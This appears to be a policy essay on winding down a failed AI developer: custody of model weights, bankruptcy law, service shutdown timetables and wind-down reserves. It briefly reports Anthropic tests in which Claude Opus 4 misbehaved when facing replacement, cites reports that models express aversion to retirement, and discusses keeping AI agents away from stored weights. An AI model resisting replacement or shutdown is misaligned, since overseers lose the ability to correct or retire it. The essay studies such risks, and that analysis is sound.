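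The person in charge would first order a freeze, stopping all training and forbidding anyone to copy, change or delete the weights. Models that customers depend on would keep running. An employee who learned of the freeze in advance could copy a model before it began. Many storage systems also erase old files automatically, and unless someone turns this off, they may erase the logs of who copied what.

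The team would then make an inventory. For each file of weights, a program computes a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The team can search every server and backup for matching fingerprints, but it will find only exact copies. A copy whose weights have been rounded to save memory, or that has been trained a little further, has a new fingerprint but keeps nearly all the original's abilities. So the team also has to look for any very large file and study the records of past transfers, and it could still miss a copy on a drive in somebody's house.

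Next, the team should cut off everyone who doesn't need access, including contractors and the developer's own AI agents. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic described tests with fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement by another model. It strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but misbehaved when the testers left it no other option. An agent that can read about the wind-down shouldn't also have the passwords to the servers that store its weights. Cutting off too many people is also dangerous because it may shut out those who could repair a fault, as the June order risked doing with Anthropic's foreign employees.

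Someone who hands over an encryption key can still keep a copy. A careful custodian would therefore decrypt the weights on its own secure machine, encrypt them again with a new key, and destroy the old key and files. Before destroying anything, it should confirm that it has the right file by loading the model, asking it a few hundred standard questions and comparing the answers with the developer's records. The cloud host may also have to help. The model developer Poolside stores the models it offers through Amazon's Bedrock service, encrypted, in an Amazon account, so a custodian would need Amazon's cooperation as well as Poolside's.

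The custodian has to persuade the safety staff to stay. Monthly bonuses might keep enough of them for half a year. The Bankruptcy Code strictly limits such bonuses for executives and other insiders, but judges can approve them more easily for ordinary employees. Even so, a rival could hire the whole monitoring team in a week. Manuals would only partly replace the team, because people who have watched a filter for two years know from experience which of its alarms are false.

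Somebody must hold the weights until a court or regulator decides what to do with them. Leaving them where they are is usually safest, since moving them creates more copies, but then somebody has to pay the host. A temporary arrangement can last for years if nobody has the authority or the money to end it. The custodian should therefore have a deadline, and instructions for what to do if no decision has been made by then.

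The final choice for each model is whether to sell, store, publish or destroy it. The inventory should record what happened to every copy, including checkpoints and versions without refusals. A sale is the hardest to control afterwards, because the buyer may resell the weights or dismiss the safety staff.

### A rival developer or a cloud host?

A rival frontier developer already guards similar weights and employs people who can run an unfamiliar model and repair its filters. No other custodian could match it on both security and skill. But it would gain commercially from studying the weights, and might close the failed developer's service to win its customers. It would also add the failed developer's best model and researchers to its own, which is a large step towards one company controlling frontier models when only a handful can build them. US merger rules can allow a deal that harms competition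 if the failing company has no less harmful buyer, and a failing frontier developer might well have none.

A cloud host may already be running the model, so it could keep customers connected without moving anything. It has good physical security and knows how to operate models at scale, but it knows less about how a particular model misbehaves. Amazon Bedrock detects abuse automatically, and no human sees customers' requests. This protects privacy but cannot replace a developer's investigators. The host's main conflict of interest is that the developer probably owes it money. A host owed $4 billion would want to keep selling access to the model, and might not switch it off on its own initiative if it became dangerous. Holding the weights would also give the host power over customers who already depend on it for computing.

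For a model in daily use, the host is probably the best temporary custodian despite these conflicts, because choosing anyone else would mean moving the weights during a crisis. Another party would need to supervise the safeguards and have the right to order a shutdown. A permanent transfer to the host would be harder to justify.

### Escrow agents, governments and research institutes

An escrow agent is a neutral company that holds something until an agreed event occurs. Software customers have for decades paid escrow agents to keep a copy of a program's source code in case the supplier goes out of business. The same arrangement could work for model weights. An escrow agent that couldn't run the model would have little reason to misuse it, but it also couldn't keep a hospital's AI agents working. Most escrow agents have not had to defend their vaults against foreign intelligence services,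 as the holder of a frontier model might. They also need clear instructions on when to release the weights. If a contract says "on insolvency", the developer may dispute that it is insolvent while its staff leave.

A government body could protect the weights better. Los Alamos has experience guarding weapons secrets and has run a frontier model on a classified network. An agency also has no creditors waiting for a sale. But a state could use a powerful model for surveillance, hacking and war, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out. If the Pentagon had custody of Claude's weights, Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would no longer constrain it. A law could forbid the custodian from running the model, and a court or a separate agency could hold the keys, but an administration might change or ignore that law.

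A public research institute, such as a university centre with its own supercomputer, would worry fewer people. It would want to study the model rather than make money from it, and it would gain little power over anyone. But universities are used to visitors and open networks, they cannot pay what developers pay for security staff, and their grants end. An institute would suit a retired model that is no longer dangerous, but not one that criminals or foreign spies would work hard to steal.

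### Dividing custody

No single custodian would suit every model, but one organisation could store the encrypted weights while others held parts of the decryption key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a key into five parts so that any three are enough to rebuild it, while two reveal nothing about it. A court, a government agency, an escrow agent, a university and a developer could each hold one part. The government could not then use the model secretly, and the weights could still be decrypted if two parts were lost.

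The arrangement works best for a model that nobody is using. To run the model, somebody has to rebuild the key and load the weights into a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. Three of the five holders could also conspire to rebuild the key, or a government could order holders in its territory to hand over their parts. Placing one or two parts abroad would make such an order less effective, but export rules might restrict this.

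### Reasons to preserve a model

A model's weights may be the best evidence of what it did. If a family claims that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, an expert can send the same messages to the same model many times and see how often it gives the same kind of answer. A later version may behave quite differently. Federal law makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation or a bankruptcy case, and courts can punish a company for destroying evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. Creditors also have reason to object to deleting the weights, because it would reduce what they could sell.

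Researchers want old models to study how behaviour changes between versions. In an online discussion of Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, a reader added that future historians will want them too. Storing two terabytes of weights on ordinary cloud servers costs a few hundred dollars a year, though strong security costs far more.

Some people also argue that models may have interests. Anthropic included this possibility among the reasons for its 2025 promise and called it the most speculative of them. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that many models, particularly older Claude models, express a strong aversion to retirement. Newer models express it much less, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to a bad relationship with Anthropic. Both findings are weak evidence about what a model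 feels, if it feels anything, because models learn to write from the work of people who fear death, and later training can change what they write about themselves.

One safety argument for preserving model weights does not depend on whether models have feelings. If a model behaves as though it cares about its future, a believable promise to keep its weights might make it less likely to resist replacement. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that later models could learn from public records whether a developer had kept its promises to earlier ones. Carelessly deleting weights in a bankruptcy would then set a bad example, though nobody knows how much effect it would have.

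### Anthropic's promise

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models and of all models in "significant internal use" from then on. The commitment lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised it for going beyond anything seen at other developers. One of his readers asked who would decide what counted as significant use and whether anyone could appeal. The wording doesn't clearly cover checkpoints or research models that only a few people have used.

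*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, repeats the promise with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. It adds that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even after the company no longer exists. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a report of its preferences. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

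The firm part of Anthropic's promise therefore ends when the company does, which is when the weights would most need a new custodian. It might fail even earlier, because a bankrupt company can go on existing for months after it has sold everything, and the buyer of its weights would have made no such promise. It is also doubtful that anyone could enforce a public statement like this in bankruptcy court. To make the promise outlast the company, Anthropic could deposit encrypted copies of the weights with a custodian now and pay for their storage in advance.

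### Proving that a copy exists

A developer could erase an old model without outsiders knowing. A method called proof of retrievability would let them check. When a developer retires a model, it divides the file into, say, a million blocks and registers a fingerprint for the whole set. An inspector later chooses 500 blocks at random, and the custodian storing the file must return a result that it could compute only if it still had those blocks. The result need not reveal the weights. If the custodian had lost 1% of the blocks, a check of 500 random blocks would miss the loss only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). To guard against smaller losses, the developer can add spare data from which the custodian could rebuild a few missing blocks.

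The proof shows that a file exists, but not that it contains the right model. A dishonest developer could register two terabytes of zeros and preserve them. To rule this out, an independent auditor would have to run the model at registration and confirm that it matched the one customers had used. The proof also cannot show that no one has stolen the model, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

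### Reasons to destroy it

Deleting every copy of a model's weights ends the risk of theft, which otherwise lasts for as long as someone stores them. If a custodian had a 2% chance each year of having a model stolen, the chance over ten years would be about 18%. If the model could help a small group cause many deaths, its value to historians would not justify that risk. The custodian could also run out of money, and someone else would then have to secure the weights.

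A dangerous model's abilities usually become more common over time. Once people can download models with the same abilities, a criminal gains very little by stealing the old one. A custodian could therefore keep the weights offline for two years and then review whether to delete them. This would be the wrong choice if the custodian could not protect the weights for those two years.

Destruction is also hard to prove, because an inspector would have to show that no copy remains anywhere. This is easier if the developer has only ever stored the model in encrypted form, because destroying every copy of the key then makes all the files useless, including forgotten backups. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and somebody could have copied it then. Inspectors can watch engineers erase the key, compare transfer records with the inventory and take sworn statements from staff. That would be stronger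 evidence than the written confirmation the Federal Trade Commission accepted from Everalbum, but it would still leave some doubt.

A developer could instead publish the weights, which would preserve the model and end the cost of guarding it. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. Publication is irreversible, so somebody has to test the model thoroughly first. The testers should remove its refusals before they start, because people who download it can do the same.

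### What if a developer closes by choice?

A developer might also decide to close while it still has money, because it believes its work is too dangerous. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that one frontier developer should do this and announce that it does not know how to make powerful AI safe. Competitors might carry on, but governments would find it harder to ignore a warning from a company that had given up hundreds of billions of dollars. As a less drastic option, the essay suggests that the company stop building stronger models and spend all its remaining resources on safety research and international coordination.

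Anthropic's founders and directors could probably decide to close the company. Under Delaware law, this normally requires approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and generally choose most of its directors. A company that the founders control has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so if the directors and founders agreed, they could apparently outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty would help the directors defend the decision in court.

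In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that the US government would demand the weights, chips and research on national security grounds, so the closure would only transfer them to a government programme or to the rival with the best political connections. The essay's author, who had not thought about it much, put the chance that the government wouldn't do this at "maybe 50/50", because most officials did not yet take the most ambitious forecasts about AI seriously. The reader answered that officials didn't need to, since the technology was already useful to the military and the government could give it to another contractor.

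Events in 2026 make the worry that the government could demand the weights more plausible. The June order showed that officials would act against a frontier developer within days, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) presented the government's power to shut the company down as a risk for its investors. But I think the government would probably find it easier to demand the weights than to enforce the demand. An order to keep foreigners away from a model is very different from an order to hand it over. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the price of a frontier model could be enormous.

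The developer could delete its weights before announcing anything, but shareholders would probably sue. Cloud companies or a government laboratory might also still have copies, and an official who wanted the model could go to them. The government would find it harder to obtain the researchers' knowledge, because it can't force them to build another model. The author doubted that the government could assemble an organisation as good as the leading developers.

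Employees could also undo a closure by moving together to another company. After OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft was reportedly ready to hire all of OpenAI's staff, and it already had rights to the technology. The board had not voted to close the company, but if it had, most of the work could have continued at Microsoft.

### Three models, three outcomes

Suppose a developer called Fellgate runs out of money in March. It sells Fellgate 6 to 4,000 businesses, including 60 hospitals. It finished training Fellgate 7 in January but held it back because the model could break into well-defended networks without human help. It retired Fellgate 3 two years ago. The court appoints a trustee, who freezes all three models. Fellgate's records list 38 copies of the weights, but a search finds 43. Four of the five unlisted copies are forgotten backups. The fifth is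 a compressed version of Fellgate 7 that a researcher made for an experiment. Its fingerprint matches nothing in the records, and the search team finds it only by looking for large files.

Fellgate 6 stays with its cloud host for 90 days, and 25 of Fellgate's safety staff receive monthly bonuses to supervise it. An investment fund bids $2.4 billion for the weights alone. A rival developer bids $2.1 billion, agrees to keep the filters running and offers jobs to the 25. The trustee prefers the rival, but creditors object to losing $300 million, and under current law the judge might well agree with them. If the rival wins, it also gets the access keys and the logs it needs to trace misuse, and the host deletes its copy unless the rival wants to keep using it.

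No bidder can show that it would keep Fellgate 7 secure, so the trustee puts one encrypted copy in a government vault with no network connection and divides the key among five holders, any three of whom can rebuild it. Engineers destroy all other copies, along with the checkpoints and the version without refusals. The holders will review the model every two years, and can delete it or let researchers use it once public models are as capable. Creditors lose an asset that somebody would have paid billions for, and they would have a strong objection because no US law clearly lets the trustee withhold it from sale. The trustee's only evidence that there was no second compressed copy is the researcher's sworn statement.

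Fellgate 3 is the easiest of the three. Testers train away its refusals and find that it is no more dangerous than models people can already download. They also check whether it repeats customers' personal details. The trustee then gives it to a university, which publishes the weights, so nobody has to guard them any longer. The trustee sends Fellgate's list of 212 unpatched software flaws to the government's cybersecurity agency, which contacts the software's makers before the safety staff leave.

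## How can services be moved or shut down without causing harm?

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its app would stay online while it looked for a buyer, and would close if nobody made an offer that let the app continue. A hospital or bank that relies on an AI service needs to know earlier whether the service will continue, because replacing a model can take months and a failing developer's money may last only weeks.

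### Which services are critical?

How badly customers need a model is better judged by comparing how long they could manage without it with how long they would take to switch to another than by how much they use it. A marketing firm may send five million requests a day and lose little if they fail, while a hospital that sends 2,000 may be unable to discharge patients. Suppose the hospital could type its own discharge letters for three days before its beds filled up, but would need forty days to test a replacement. Its patients would suffer for the remaining thirty-seven days. A bank might manage only two hours without fraud checks, but it would be safe if it had a second model that it could start within one hour. British financial regulators already require banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is how long it could be down before the harm became intolerable.

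A developer can't safely move or shut down a service alone, because it often doesn't know what its model is used for. A hospital, for example, may have bought its letter-writing program from a software company that reaches the model through a cloud host. The developer would have to ask cloud hosts and software companies who their users are, and some would be slow to answer.

Many institutions use AI, but surveys provide less evidence about what would stop without it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 75% of the British financial firms they surveyed used AI, and that three suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. Nearly half the firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. In the same year, 66% of the US doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association used AI at work, often for paperwork such as visit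 notes, which doctors can write by hand, at least for a while.

The time institutions give themselves to switch is better evidence of how much they depend on a service. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude in 2026, though it had plenty of money and strong political reasons to hurry. Developers can also misjudge how users will react to losing a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and brought it back for paying users within days because so many people complained.

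### Chips, power and people

A developer runs a large model by loading its weights onto a group of chips that work together, so the failure of a few can stop the whole group. Other computers check who the customer is, filter requests and answers, and keep the logs. All of this hardware needs electricity, cooling, and engineers on call to fix it. A cloud host can supply most of this, but the developer's engineers may be the only people who understand the software that runs the model.

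Winding down takes less computing than carrying on, because the developer can stop training new models. Suppose it rents 200,000 chips and uses 80,000 of them to serve customers. It could switch off the other 120,000 on the first day, but might still have to pay for them. A bankrupt company generally has to keep or reject a contract as a whole. If one contract covered all 200,000 chips, the developer would need the supplier's consent to keep only the 80,000 it needed. It could avoid this problem by renting the chips that serve customers under a separate contract while it was still healthy.

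*The New Distressed Asset*, an article for investors and buyers by attorneys at the law firm Spencer Fane, ranks contracts for computing and storage a close second in value to a failed AI company's accumulated data. For customers, the contracts matter more than the data, because the data alone can't keep the service running.

### Which suppliers could cut off a bankrupt developer?

Many supply contracts contain an "ipso facto" clause, which lets the supplier end the contract if its customer becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy. Section 365(e) of the US Bankruptcy Code makes most of these clauses unenforceable once a bankruptcy case begins. A cloud host therefore usually has to keep supplying the developer as long as the developer pays its new bills. In Chapter 11 the developer can often take months to decide whether to keep the contract, though the host can ask the judge to set a deadline.

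This protection starts only when the developer files for bankruptcy. A host that properly ended the contract for missed payments a week earlier has no duty to restore it. The law also doesn't require anyone to renew a contract that expires. Anthropic bought some of its computing in 2026 on short-term contracts. If a bankrupt developer had done the same, its host could wait for the contract to expire and then rent the chips to a rival.

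Some suppliers can still use their ipso facto clauses. A lender does not have to keep lending, and owners of patents and copyrights can often end a licence because the law lets them choose who uses their work. Spencer Fane's attorneys warn that some training data licences let the owner end them if the developer goes bankrupt. No court has decided whether the developer could then lawfully keep using a model it had already trained on that data.

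Section 366 stops utilities, including electricity suppliers, from cutting off a bankrupt customer over bills from before the bankruptcy, but in Chapter 11 the customer has only 30 days to provide a deposit or other assurance that it will pay new ones. Companies usually ask the court to settle the amount quickly. Character.AI filed a motion about its utilities the day after its petition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A developer that buys power in advance from a generating company may have less protection, because section 556 lets some sellers end forward contracts when the buyer goes bankrupt, and courts have treated some electricity contracts as forward contracts. A cloud host probably doesn't count as a utility, since its customers can usually buy from someone else.

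In bankruptcy, a developer that leases a whole data-centre building has 120 days to decide whether to keep the lease, and the judge can add 90 more. Its engineers can still leave at any time. A solvent developer that has lost permission to operate doesn't get bankruptcy protections unless it files. Until then, its suppliers can use whatever exit clauses it agreed to.

### Safeguards until the last query

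A developer has to keep its filters, monitoring and access controls running until the model has answered its last request. The risk of misuse may grow as the shutdown approaches. Banning an account deters little when the service has a week left, and anyone who wants to train a copy of the model on its answers has a reason to collect as many as possible before the service closes.

Monitoring costs don't fall in proportion to the number of customers. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, more than eight full-time jobs, however many customers remain. A manager who cuts the monitoring team by 90% because traffic has fallen by 90% will leave some nights uncovered.

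Engineers can program the model's servers to reject any request that the safety filters have not checked. If an unpaid supplier then switched off the filters, the model would stop instead of running without them. But the hospitals using the model would lose their service, so the filters need supply contracts and backup power at least as reliable as the model's.

### When a British energy supplier fails

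Britain has moved millions of customers away from failed energy companies while keeping their gas and electricity on. Households buy energy from retail suppliers, which mostly buy it wholesale. When a supplier becomes insolvent, the regulator, Ofgem, normally appoints another company as "supplier of last resort" to take on its customers. To choose one, Ofgem asks the other suppliers what they would charge, whether they could supply the extra energy, and what they would do about money customers had paid in advance. Ofgem can order a company to step in but prefers a volunteer.

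Two energy suppliers, Rebel Energy with about 90,000 customers and Tomato Energy with about 23,000, failed in the year to March 2026, according to Ofgem's *Supplier Financial Resilience Report 2026* (2026). British Gas took on the customers of both. Ofgem had already found evidence that Tomato was breaking the regulator's financial rules. In April 2025, it banned the company from seeking new customers and from making non-essential payments such as dividends. Tomato stopped trading almost seven months later.

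Bulb, an energy supplier with 1.5 million customers, was a much harder case. It failed in November 2021, during a rise in wholesale prices, and was the largest of 29 suppliers to fail between July 2021 and May 2022. Officials judged it too big for a supplier of last resort, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The High Court instead put it into special administration, with government funding. This procedure is designed to keep customers supplied at the lowest practicable cost until someone rescues the company or takes over its business.

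Administrators from the advisory firm Teneo ran Bulb for 13 months, and service continued as normal, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). The bank running the sale approached 77 possible buyers and received one final bid, from Octopus Energy. Before Octopus could take the customers, it needed Shell, its wholesale supplier, to provide their energy. Shell wanted security for payment, which the government helped provide by lending £1.06 billion. On December 20, 2022, a previously unused legal transfer scheme moved Bulb's customers, licence and some of its debts into a new company, which Octopus immediately bought. Octopus Energy's *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* (2024) adds that 94% of Bulb's employees accepted jobs with Octopus, which moved all the customers to its own computer systems within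 six months.

The rescue cost taxpayers almost nothing in the end. The National Audit Office had estimated the government's total outlay at £3.02 billion, and the official forecaster had once expected a cost of £6.5 billion. Octopus made its last payment in September 2024, having repaid more than £3 billion in total. Utility Week's *Octopus to repay £3bn in costs related to Bulb acquisition* reported that an official's letter that year put the outstanding cost at about £6.1 million, although the final figure had to wait until the administration ended. In its annual accounts, the energy department, DESNZ, valued its remaining claim on Bulb at zero in March 2025, down from £2.9 billion a year earlier. Octopus says the government made a £1.5 billion profit, but that figure leaves out the cost of running the administration, which was more than £1 billion.

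Much of this result was due to luck. The government had agreed to pay for the customers' energy during the first winter after the sale and be repaid later, and it gained about £1.28 billion when wholesale prices fell. The suppliers that collapsed before Bulb cost the public an estimated £2.7 billion through energy bills, according to the energy news site Current±.

### What would carry over to AI?

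Energy supply is much easier to transfer than an AI service, because households receive the same gas through the same pipe whichever company bills them, and they don't have to do anything. If a rival took over an AI developer's customers but not its model, each hospital would have to test the rival's model before relying on it. An AI supplier of last resort would therefore need the right to run the old model for some months, with its safeguards, and enough chips to run it on. A rival developer might need a cloud host's computing, and the host might ask for financial security, as Shell did when Octopus needed its energy.

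Ofgem's early restrictions would be easier to apply to AI developers. A ban on new sign-ups would keep a failing developer from taking on customers it would soon have to move. Since 2022 suppliers have also had to give Ofgem forty working days' notice before they agree to sell their customers or change owners. The same notice from an AI developer would give officials about eight weeks to check whether a buyer could keep the weights secure, though a company nearly out of cash might not last that long.

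The most useful feature of Bulb's special administration is probably the administrators' legal duty to customers. It required them to keep the service running, whereas managers in a Chapter 11 case have little reason to do so once closing it would raise more for creditors. A special administration for AI could combine that duty with a new company to hold the service, much as a bridge bank holds deposits. This arrangement would still need a buyer or an end date. A buyer may be hard to find, since Bulb attracted only one final bid in a market with dozens of suppliers, and only a handful of companies could run a frontier model.

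Together, the two procedures moved 4.2 million households between 2021 and early 2025, according to Ofgem's *Powering Trust* (2025). Ofgem had handled many small failures before Bulb's, experience that an AI authority would lack.

### Exit plans at financial firms

Customers can also prepare for a supplier's failure themselves. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires this of banks, insurers and many other financial firms. If a technology supplier supports one of a firm's critical or important functions, the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier, including if the supplier fails. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and the service. The firm must test the plan, and its contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

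The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) defines technology services broadly enough to include a model that a bank uses over the internet. The bank would probably need an exit plan if it relied on the model to detect fraud, but not if its staff only used it to polish emails. EU supervisors can also directly oversee suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

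In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to plan for a "stressed exit" from important suppliers, for example if a supplier becomes insolvent. These plans can cover AI models. Since January 2025, British regulators have had rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. A designated supplier must prepare for the orderly end of its services, which is close to a wind-down duty. The rules could apply to a frontier developer only if the Treasury designated it.

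A bank's plan for switching developers may not work in a US bankruptcy, because the bankrupt developer could reject the contract, including the promised transition period. Plans that look sound individually could also fail together. If 200 banks all named the same two rival developers as alternatives, those rivals might not have enough chips for all 200 in the same week. A bank can improve its chances by keeping copies of its instructions, test questions and past results, so that it can test a new model without the old developer's help. Hospitals and government offices need the same records, but the financial rules don't cover those organizations.

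### Restricting a model by degrees

A developer can withdraw a model in stages. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release, describes five kinds of restriction: blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. In one imagined incident, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country. The developer limits hourly requests for every customer except safety-critical users it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It also helps the critical users it missed switch to other systems.

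The proposal also recommended writing the right to impose such restrictions into customers' contracts. But it assumed that the developer would survive, repair the model and restore service, so it needs some changes for a company that is closing. Its most useful part is the list of safety-critical users. The June 2026 order against Anthropic at first had no exception for such users.

Later work has concentrated on preventing emergencies. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies at generative AI services, with four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) built on the first two phases, with a stated interest more in prevention than in response. Researchers have given much less attention to how to close a service safely once an emergency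 has begun.

Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Its customers can usually move to a newer Claude model under the same contract, often with small changes to their software. Customers of a developer that is shutting down would also have to find a new supplier, so 60 days would probably be too short for many of them.

### Stopping agents safely

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a task and a record of what has happened so far, the model chooses the next action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. If the model goes offline, the program may retry a few times and then stop partway through the task.

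Suppose an agent has recorded 180 of a company's 300 supplier payments as sent when its model stops. The bank may also have received payment 181, even though the agent recorded no reply. Another agent that continued from the record could pay that supplier again. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can reject a duplicate, and by checking with the bank before restarting.

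A closing developer should therefore stop agents from taking on new tasks some days before it switches off the model. Agents can finish short tasks. On longer ones, they should continue to a safe stopping point, such as the end of one patient's record, and leave a note of what they have done, what remains and what should not be repeated. A member of the customer's staff should read the note before another agent takes over. Some customers' software switches automatically to a second developer's model if the first does not respond. That is useful for a chatbot, but a replacement agent would take over a half-finished job with all the first agent's permissions, possibly without anyone having tested it on that work.

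Agents also hold passwords and digital keys for email, files and bank accounts, and many of these keep working after the model stops running. Customers should cancel them themselves, because they can't be sure that a failed developer has deleted every copy. They should do this just after the handover, since cancelling too early may leave an agent unable to finish a task.

Scheduled actions are easier to miss. An agent may have set up a warehouse's monthly order for 500 boxes of gloves that it was supposed to check against the stock each time. If the agent were shut down, the orders would continue without that check. Any program it had left running on the customer's computers would also continue. The developer can list the schedules on its own systems, but customers would have to search their own computers for any others.

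### A closing timetable of 180 days

Suppose nobody wants to buy Fellgate 6, the hypothetical model with 4,000 business customers, 60 of them hospitals. The trustee has enough money to run it for another 180 days and no reason to think that doing so would be too dangerous. The trustee could close it as follows.

| Day | Customers and agents | Computers, safeguards and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fellgate announces the closing date and stops new sign-ups | Training stops, while all safeguards continue |
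| 1–20 | Staff contact customers and resellers and list the critical users | The trustee secures chips, power and networks until day 180, and safety staff accept bonuses to stay |
| 30 | Agents can no longer schedule actions after day 100 | Engineers help critical users test other models |
| 60 and 75 | The service stops for an hour, with advance warning, for everyone not on the critical list | Staff look for critical users they have missed |
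| 90 | Agents stop taking new tasks | Engineers watch for tasks that cannot reach a safe stopping point |
| 100 | Agents hand over their remaining work, and customers cancel their passwords | Monitors check that no agent is still active |
| 120 | Service ends for everyone except critical users | The trustee gives up most of the chips but keeps monitoring staff on duty at all hours |
| 165 | The last critical user switches to another model | The model and its safeguards stay on standby |
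| 173 | Fellgate 6 goes offline for good | Engineers switch off the model first and the filters afterwards |
| 174–180 | Customers collect any remaining data | Staff send logs and weights to their custodians, delete other copies and close the last server |

The one-hour outages are meant to find users who never answered a letter. The code-hosting company GitHub has used short planned outages the same way before retiring old features. A clinic that doesn't know its booking system depends on Fellgate 6 will find out at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, when Fellgate's engineers are at work. If Fellgate then adds the clinic to the critical list, it will still have more than three months to switch.

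If Fellgate announces the closure on the day it files for bankruptcy, the 120-day limit on building leases will expire while hospitals are still using the model. The trustee would have to ask the judge for more time well before the limit expires. Fellgate's safety staff could shrink from 25 to about ten after day 120, but those who remained would need a particularly good reason to stay until the end.

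The timetable could go wrong in several ways. Most customers might leave in the first month and stop paying fees, while Fellgate still had to pay for chips, power and monitoring. If rivals didn't have enough computing for the hospitals by day 165, a cloud host could run a small copy of the model, with some of Fellgate's safety staff, until the hospitals could move. If someone found on day 40 that Fellgate 6 could help attackers shut down a power grid, the trustee would have to bring the whole schedule forward. It would stop the agents and cut off general users at once, and keep the hospitals connected only if the safeguards could block the attack.

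## Who would take charge of a failing developer, and who would pay?

In the Fellgate example, the trustee could take 180 days to close Fellgate 6 only because there was enough money to keep the model running. A real developer might have almost no money left when it goes bankrupt, and no US authority has a duty to step in or a fund to pay for the wind-down. A receiver without money can do little more than switch the model off, so the choice of receiver depends partly on how much the wind-down would cost.

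### How large a reserve would a wind-down need?

A closing service costs more to run than its remaining customers pay. To work out the reserve, add up each month's computing, staff, and custody and legal costs, subtract that month's revenue, and then add the monthly gaps together:

Reserve = sum over all months of (computing + staff + custody and legal − revenue)

The table applies this to an invented developer that closes over six months. The figures are in millions of dollars. Staff cost 40 a month, and custody and legal work costs 20.

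| Month | Computing | Staff, custody and legal | Expected revenue | Gap | Revenue if it drops a month sooner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 60 | 250 | 110 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 250 | 60 | 180 | 130 | 110 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 60 | 110 | 150 | 50 | 210 |
| 4 | 120 | 60 | 50 | 130 | 20 | 160 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 120 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 950 | 360 | 610 | **700** | 360 | **950** |

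The developer needs $700 million if customers leave at the expected pace, and $950 million if they leave a month sooner. If it had saved only $700 million and customers left early, it would start the fourth month with $110 million but need $160 million to finish it. The money would run out about three weeks into the month, possibly with hospitals still connected. Customers who hear that a supplier is closing have good reason to leave early, so it is safer to plan for $950 million.

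Computing contracts can affect the size of the reserve even more. If the developer had to keep paying $300 million a month for chips it no longer used, the reserve would rise from $700 million to $1.55 billion. Doubling the remaining staff's pay would add only $240 million.

This developer is also small. It earns $250 million in its first month, while Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. A proportional reserve for Anthropic would be about $16 billion, roughly a ninth of the cash, investments and credit it had in September.

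### How nuclear operators set money aside

US nuclear operators have had to save for the closure of their plants for decades. Under 10 CFR 50.75, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, the owner of a power reactor must show that it will have enough money to remove the radioactive material after the plant closes. The minimum is $105 million for a large pressurised-water reactor and $135 million for a large boiling-water reactor, in 1986 dollars. Owners adjust these sums every year for the cost of labour, energy and waste burial, which brings them to several hundred million dollars today.

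An owner can pay the full amount before the plant starts, or provide a guarantee, such as a bank's letter of credit or a promise from a financially strong parent company. Owners whose customers' bills include a charge for decommissioning can build up the fund over the plant's life. The savings go into a trust that the owner does not control. Owners report the balance to the NRC every two years, then every year once the plant is within five years of closing.

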